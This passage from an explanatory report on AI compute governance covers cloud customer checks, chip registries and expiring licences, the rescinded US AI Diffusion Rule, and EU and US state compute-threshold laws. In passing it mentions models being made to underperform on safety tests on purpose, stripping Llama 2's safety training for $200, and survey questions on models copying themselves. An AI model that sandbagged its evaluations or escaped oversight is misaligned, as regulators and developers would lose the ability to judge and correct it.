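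Even a finished system would have depended on the most dangerous models continuing to need very large training runs, and on those runs continuing to need data-centre chips. The second assumption had a sound technical basis in 2023. An H100 exchanges data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Researchers had begun to train models over slow connections, but this made training substantially slower. And once a developer has trained a forbidden model, anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on consumer hardware, which Shavit deliberately left out of the system.

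### Know-your-customer checks for cloud companies

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring cloud companies to establish who their largest customers are before letting them use enough compute to train a leading model. The threshold would start at about the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, so the scheme would affect only a handful of projects.

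Above that threshold, the provider would record the customer's directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would verify these details in government registers, ask what the compute was for, and keep checking for changes. It would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding, being on BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations, or requesting far more compute than current leading models used.

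Renting out compute has an advantage over exporting chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller cannot recall a chip. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would push those customers towards other suppliers. They wanted BIS to require a licence only when a company on the Entity List sought compute above the threshold.

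The scheme needed no new hardware, since providers could calculate each customer's FLOP from the chip-hours on its bill. The conversion depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips, though Egan and Heim call it easy. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. That would take 5.6 million H100-hours at peak speed, or 13.9 million at the useful speed assumed earlier, and a rule would have to specify which figure to use. Developing a model, including experiments, can also take two to four times the compute of the final run, so a customer could exceed the threshold without any single training run that large.

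Egan and Heim worried more about "structuring", a trick from banking. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the report. An AI developer could likewise take work that just reaches the compute threshold and divide it among three providers. Each would see only a third of the total, too little to trigger even the first of the warnings that Egan and Heim suggest at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

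Egan and Heim expected this to be uncommon, because developers prefer one tightly connected cluster and usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team. That is reasonable for a run that uses all the chips at once, but a developer could also train with one provider for a month, save the weights and continue with the next, which needs no fast connection between the two. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law might restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim asked the American authorities to publish guidance on this.

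Enforcement was another weak point. The US passed its main bank-reporting law in 1970, but regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and most banks did not comply. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. By 2023 the Treasury had a specialised unit for financial crime, with a proposed budget of $229 million for the following year. Cloud computing had no equivalent regulator, and a new office at the Commerce Department would at first have known much less about the industry than the companies it supervised.

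The legal basis was incomplete as well. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but the department had not yet put the order into effect. Egan and Heim suggested building on that order, but thought that extending the scheme to companies' own data centres would probably need a further one. Without the extension, the scheme would miss companies like Meta, which trains on its own machines.

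Know-your-customer checks for compute providers, proposed in October 2023, came closest of that year's proposals to becoming a rule. Biden's executive order adopted a version for foreign customers the same month, and the Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2024.

### Registered chips, licensed chips and the nuclear model

Fist and Grunewald (2023) proposed a chip registry with random inspections to counter smuggling. In Sastry and colleagues' version, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to trace missing chips. An inspector would only have to confirm that a chip was at its recorded location. If smugglers had taken 1% of the chips in a region, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

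This is far less demanding than Shavit's design, but it would not show what a chip was computing. It also required a cheap way to identify each chip, which was still an open problem. Outside the US, inspectors would need the host government's consent. Later researchers tried to replace visits with remote checks of a chip's location. Sastry and colleagues worried less about unregistered production, because a factory for advanced chips is so hard to build.

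Regulators could use a registry to find a diverted chip after the fact. In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed making such a chip useless by requiring a licence that expires. Sastry and colleagues described a similar mechanism a month later. A small security processor on the chip would hold a cryptographically signed digital certificate, which the regulator would renew periodically, probably through the chipmaker. A chip with an expired certificate would slow down or stop. Under a stricter variant, a very large training run could start only after several parties had given signed approval, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person.

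The cryptography was familiar, but the chips would have to withstand owners who had years of physical access and strong reasons to break the lock. The mechanism would also create a new security risk, because anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the firmware might be able to switch off thousands of chips at once, including ones that hospitals or banks relied on. When BIS revised the export controls in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers, which suggests that it had no method ready to require.

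Baker (2023) drew on nuclear arms control to design an international inspection system. His ideas included continuous video monitoring of key machines in chip factories and checks on purchases of materials to reveal undeclared production. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compared chips with enriched uranium, noting that both are hard to make and that inspectors can count both. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in chipmaking rely on a single manufacturer, while each sensitive item on the international list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59.

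Governing AI chips differs from nuclear arms control in other ways. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect uranium. A country with a leaked bomb design still needs the material for a bomb, but anyone with leaked model weights can skip the training run. Nuclear inspections also grew out of decades of crises and negotiation. Baker's system needed a treaty before it could begin, and no government had proposed one for AI chips.

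### Readiness, risks and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that some of the ideas were already being piloted while others still needed basic research. Their appendix of research directions covers how secure and feasible it would be to enforce rules through the chips themselves, the problems of a chip registry, and possible ways to prove facts about a planned training run without disclosing its other details.

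They also gave reasons for caution that better engineering would not remove. Almost everything people do now involves computing, so a system that reveals what computers are doing could expose private lives as well as trade secrets. Cloud customers expect that even their provider will not look at their work. Badly designed monitoring could break that expectation, and a repressive government might want that to happen.

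On economic cost, Sastry and colleagues point out that the digital economy makes up about 10% of American output and grew partly because people could build things without asking permission. Identity checks with a high threshold are a small burden at first. But a developer whose largest run is at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months if its runs double in size every six months, in line with the trend since 2010. A rule meant for a few giants could then cover much of the industry unless the threshold keeps rising.

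Concentration of power may be the hardest of these problems, because some proposals work by concentrating it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a government reserve that would buy AI chips and release them slowly to control the pace of progress, and an international laboratory for advanced AI modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Either would give a few officials unusual influence over a whole field of technology. Large companies might capture the regulator, and an oppressive government could take over a central institution more easily than many separate ones. Requiring several signatures for a training run spreads control in one sense but also gives every signatory a veto.

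They proposed five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing and ordinary chips out of the rules.
- Use methods that protect privacy, ideally ones that tell a regulator only whether a company complied.
- Control compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for fines or compensation afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write limits on the regulator's powers into law, with public consultation, court review and protection for whistleblowers.

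The first was already realistic for rules like Biden's. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting the computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions about speed and price imply about $520 million, so individuals and university laboratories were even further from the threshold than the paper claimed. The second was partly a hope, because its checks on what a chip was doing relied on the kind of technology that Shavit's design still lacked.

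The guardrails also have drawbacks. Excluding small-scale computing protects ordinary users, but it also leaves some dangers outside the rules. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one graphics processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues proposed addressing such dangers by using the large, governable clusters early to develop defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The yearly review is hard to apply to limits built into chips, because a regulator can change a number in a rule within months, but a hardware limit lasts as long as the chip.

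## American reporting and licensing rules that were drafted and withdrawn, 2024 to 2026

By mid-2025, the US had dropped almost every compute policy it had planned in 2023 apart from the chip controls. The Commerce Department had proposed two rules under Biden's executive order, one on cloud customers and one on large training runs, but apparently finished neither. President Trump had revoked the order. BIS had announced that it would not enforce a much larger export rule that the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office.

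### Customer checks for cloud companies

The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes a hacking problem in which foreign attackers rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not record who their customers were. There was also concern that such attackers could use large AI clusters to train models to help with their attacks.

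The draft contained the training reports and reseller checks that Biden had ordered, and also required cloud companies to verify the identity of their own foreign customers. If abuse continued, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole country. A company with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

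The identity checks came from an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, and only the duties on AI training and resellers came from Biden's order. The department had asked for advice on Trump's order in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected substantial costs. At the time, cloud companies collected no standard set of customer data and normally asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters thought capable hackers would get around any check, and others thought foreign customers would move to providers outside the US.

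The point about evasion is much weaker for AI training. A hacker needs only a few servers and perhaps a false name, whereas renting enough computing power for a training run at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations costs over $100 million. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that customers of that size usually negotiate with a sales team.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, almost nine months before Biden left office. There is no sign that the department issued a final rule before or after he left.

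### Regular reports on large training runs

The government did collect some reports under Biden's order. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning powerful general-purpose models. It confirmed this collection in September in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the government learned.

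The September proposal would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

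BIS also revised the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for sparse calculations. But it did not specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could still be either 51,000 or 101,000 H100s.

The burden looked small. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that compliance would take a total of 5,000 working hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

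BIS also responded more fully to the objection, raised by the Mercatus Center and others, that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the survey. It argued that makers of military equipment would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. That is a plausible defence purpose for much of the survey, but it fits less well with the questions about whether a model can copy itself. BIS justified those by the need to prepare the defence industry for hostile uses of AI.

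Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for broader reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*).

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, leaving BIS about three months to finish the rule before the change of government. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from mid-November. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy. BIS does not appear to have issued a final reporting rule since.

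The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order another survey. It also left Trump's 2021 order in place, which meant the Commerce Department could have gone ahead with identity checks for foreign cloud customers without the parts on AI.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. It took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and some security requirements for data centres would not apply until January 2026. As Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains, it created a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. A buyer's treatment then depended on which of three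 groups its country belonged to:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without a numerical limit.
- **Countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau.** China, Russia, Iran and 19 others remained largely shut out.
- **Everyone else.** This group included India, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and most of the world's other countries. They could buy chips, within limits.

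The buyer's location and the headquarters of its parent company both mattered, so a Chinese company could not open an office in Germany to qualify as a buyer from an allied country.

Sales to the allies carried some conditions, although the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claimed that "no restrictions" applied. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an allied buyer had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS once the order reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

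For the middle group, BIS set a national allowance of 790 million TPP, a figure that Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The National Law Review gives an H100's score as 15,832, so the exact conversion is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100-equivalents

At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The allowance was sizeable for a single developer, but it had to serve a whole country. Newer chips also used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so the allowance would cover only about 22,000 of them.

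Several kinds of purchase did not count towards the national total:

| Route for buyers outside the allied group | Limit | H100-equivalents | Counted against the national allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country | About 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, if the government had signed an agreement with the US | 1.58 billion TPP per country | About 99,800 | Yes |
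| National authorised operator | Set per company | 320,000 over two years | No |
| Universal authorised operator | 7% of the company's worldwide AI capacity in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which explains why BIS let small orders through.

Under the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a company could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a "validated end user" by meeting strict standards for ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. Universal status was open only to companies from the US and the allied countries, while national status was open to any company from outside the embargoed group. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that validated end users' chips did not count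 towards the national total, so a single company with national status could bring in more than six times the allowance of the country it was in. In practice, the limit on a country such as Malaysia was how many operators BIS would approve, and the rule did not last long enough to show what that number would be.

The rule also made the weights of some AI models subject to export controls for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on controlled American chips. Companies from allied countries could store their weights in most of the world, provided that the data centre met BIS's security standards. BIS warned cloud companies that they could share responsibility for an illegal export if they helped a company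 from outside the allied group train such a model without asking whether it planned to take the weights abroad.

The rule exempted open models of any size. A control on copying can do little about a file that anyone can download, but the exemption also let a developer avoid the rule by publishing its model.

### The arguments over the Diffusion Rule

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It also expected large benefits when trustworthy organisations ran advanced models securely. BIS therefore concluded that the US should decide where the largest clusters went and how well their owners had to guard them.

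The White House also argued for the rule on commercial grounds. It wanted the world's AI to run on American technology and the most advanced training to stay in the United States, and it thought most orders would go through faster because they fell below the 1,700-chip line. It also expected the rule to make smuggling harder, because a Chinese buyer could use a company in Malaysia or the Emirates as a front if BIS controlled sales there only lightly.

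On the day the rule came out, Nvidia complained that the government had written it in secret, that it covered technology already found in gaming computers, and that it would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. Oracle had warned a week earlier that the rule would hand much of the global market to Chinese suppliers. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the rule's numerical caps but keep its security standards.

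These companies had different commercial interests. Nvidia wanted to sell as many chips as possible to anyone allowed to buy them. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the rule was meant to route most foreign purchases through a handful of large American cloud companies, so those companies could also expect to gain from some of it.

Allied governments objected to the ranking. The rule split the EU's single market by exempting only 10 of the 27 member states, including Germany but not Poland. The European Commission protested publicly on the day of release, saying that all member states should be able to buy American chips without limits.

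*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule would have done economic damage well beyond Europe. Defenders of the rule pointed out that most AI data centres were already in the US and allied countries. CSIS replied that this understated the damage to Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Gulf states. That is a fair criticism of the caps, since existing capacity is a poor guide to the planned projects a cap would block. It is unclear how much of that investment the rule would have stopped, because much of it could have gone to authorised operators.

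### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Commerce's 2025 announcement that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule was legally a promise to repeal it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to issue a formal notice and a replacement later. The rule stayed on the books until its formal repeal in November 2026, but in the meantime exporters had an assurance that nobody would punish them for ignoring it.

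The export controls from before 2025 continued to apply, as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients. On the same day, BIS also published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing diversion, and a warning about the use of advanced Chinese chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). These three documents explained how BIS interpreted its existing rules, but did not replace the national allowances or the control on model weights.

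### The draft of early 2026

BIS sent a possible replacement to other agencies for review on 26 February 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". A week later, Alper and Nellis described a document setting out what officials were considering. The conditions rose with the size of the installation:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To avoid that, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
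- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the American government.
- For up to 200,000, American export officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees.

The draft also imposed conditions on close allies, which Biden's rule had largely exempted. It did not control model weights. The software condition resembles the limits on chip-to-chip connections that researchers suggested in 2023, when no chip could enforce such limits. A software lock is easier to introduce than a new chip, but the machine's owner would have years to work out how to remove it.

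The Commerce Department said it modelled the proposal on the deals in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the US in return for chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the proposal could reduce diversion to China and make the largest AI clusters more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were far too broad, and raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. That concern seems justified for the investment condition, because investing in an American data centre doesn't stop anyone from smuggling chips out of a foreign one. The site visits and monitoring have a much clearer security purpose.

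The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, after 15 days, without posting a reason. Business Today's *US Withdraws Proposed AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) quotes an American official who said that the text "was always a draft" and that the discussions had been preliminary. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration about how to combine global AI dominance with national security.

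In spring 2025, the administration may have intended to repeal only part of the Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's regulatory agenda from that spring, in which BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and write a simpler framework.

### Why the rules failed

The change of government is the clearest reason the reporting rule was never finalized, since Trump revoked the order that called for it. Practical difficulty is a poor explanation, because BIS had already run the survey once, expected the rule to affect few companies and had a workable draft. But the Biden administration had also left itself little time to finish by waiting until September 2024 to propose the rule.

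The cloud rule's central requirement began under Trump and did not become binding at any point in Biden's term, so a change of party cannot fully explain the outcome. Industry had warned about cost, evasion and lost customers since 2021, and the department responded to some of these complaints by offering exemptions. The complaints may also have slowed the final rule, but that is a guess.

Industry got much of what it wanted on the Diffusion Rule, but the timing alone does not prove that lobbying decided the outcome. The administration went further than Microsoft had asked by dropping the security standards along with the caps. But BIS's complaint about the rule's burdens matched what Nvidia and Oracle had been saying, so their opposition very likely helped.

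BIS cited harm to allies as one of its reasons, and complaints from Europe show that the harm was real. That reason is hard to reconcile with the 2026 draft, which would have put conditions on all the allies instead of ranking them. The two decisions are more consistent if the administration objected mainly to fixed categories, which left it less to bargain with.

Doubts about whether the rules were workable have the least evidence behind them. Nobody tested the national allowances, because BIS abandoned them before exporters had to comply. The best evidence concerns the Commerce Department's 2026 draft. People familiar with it told Freifeld that it seemed quite burdensome, although the department had itself called Biden's framework "burdensome".

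## Laws that use training-compute thresholds, and the dispute over the measure

The EU and three American states have enacted laws that impose duties on developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold, an approach the federal government abandoned in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, but the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers may still train models above these thresholds, but they must assess the models' risks, disclose certain information and report serious incidents.

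### The EU's two figures

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it defines mainly by capability. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Meta's 16,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 18 days at the useful speed assumed earlier.

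A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its number of users, the quality of its training data or other criteria. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2024, and a few others, including GPT-4, were estimated to have passed it.

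The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have two more years to bring models already on the market into compliance.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before that date, introduced a lower figure for deciding which models are general-purpose. As SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much training takes about 70,000 H100-hours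 and costs roughly $390,000 at the rental price Sastry and colleagues used. Developers of models between the two figures have lighter duties, such as technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* described the lower figure as indicative and fairly easy for companies to apply.

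Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly outside these rules. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission will generally treat the result as a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure also given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Fine-tuning has usually needed far less. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the compute used in the main training run, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

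The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

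### The American states and 10^26

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside auditor. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify customers who wanted to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim had proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

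A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents it as the milder successor. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, as well as the original training run. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and there is no cost condition.

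These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

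However, the penalty clause covers only large developers. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's largest models, fail to report an accident and face no civil penalty under that clause.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost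 a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

New York's amended law still differs from California's in some ways. The amended text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years.

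Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law's definitions and thresholds closely resemble those of California and New York, and that it stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

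| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk; 10^23 for general-purpose models, in guidance | Developer can contest the presumption; Commission can designate smaller models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
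| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
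| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state penalties are small for the companies most likely to cross the 10^26 threshold. The $600 million maximum in the EU example above is 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but did not impose one, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

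A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Neither appears to have removed any of the three laws by early December 2026. California's law includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Who checks the figure

Developers calculate their own training compute, and the enacted laws give no one else a technical means to confirm it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same reliance on self-reporting in the EU, in Biden's order and in Britain's voluntary arrangements, none of which had an independent technical check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

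The state laws don't require developers to publish their training compute. California's list of contents for a report on a new model includes the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses, but not the compute used to train it. New York copied that list. Each company decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and any company that decides it has not can skip the report. New York's earlier bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, made this explicit for its cost condition, which used the cost "reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". EU developers must record training compute in their technical documentation, which the Commission can request, but they still supply the number themselves.

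Illinois' audits will not catch a company that falsely claims to be below the threshold, because that company will not hire an auditor. A bill in the New York State Legislature to let third parties verify that large developers follow their own safety plans has the same limitation. A whistleblower or a cloud company's billing records could expose a false compute figure, but developers that use their own data centres have no such billing records. Chips that securely record their own workloads are still at the research stage.

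Honest developers can also disagree about how much compute a model used, because there is no standard method for calculating it. Heim and Koessler do not think the details matter much when the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error shifts the date on which developers reach the threshold by only six months. That is a reasonable answer for a legislature, but it does not help a company whose estimate is close to the threshold.

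SB 53 is also unclear about models trained by more than one company. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but on a literal reading neither company has used enough compute to be covered.

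California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider, among other criteria, whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They would therefore use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs.

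A developer can estimate compute before training begins, in time to improve security against theft of the weights. The developer can test for dangerous capabilities only once the model exists, and those tests can miss capabilities the model has. A company could also pick favourable tests or make the model underperform on purpose. Compute is harder to manipulate because, with a given method, using less of it generally produces a weaker model.

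A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million and one of 10^26 costs $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call "rather optimistic".

Laws in other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out risk assessments, even though a smaller platform might do more harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, acknowledges that any threshold is a compromise between what should trigger scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

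The best-known critique is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which concludes that thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that two models with equal compute can carry very different risks, because one has had safety training and the other has not. This is a weak objection to a threshold that only selects models for testing, since the tests can tell the two apart. The dispute is about the models that fall below the threshold and are never tested.

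### Small models and better algorithms

Hooker shows that small models have overtaken much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% between 2022 and 2024. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

But the laws set their thresholds in operations, not parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the formula in the first section, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, only about five times as much. Both models are also below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the comparison does not show that the threshold misclassified either one.

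The more serious problem behind these examples is that the compute needed for a given level of performance is steadily falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that it halves every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. This is the estimate BlueDot cited.

Suppose the gain is threefold a year. From October 2023, when Biden set the American line, to December 2026 is 38 months, or 3.17 years. The compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start is then:

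10^26 / 3^3.17 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

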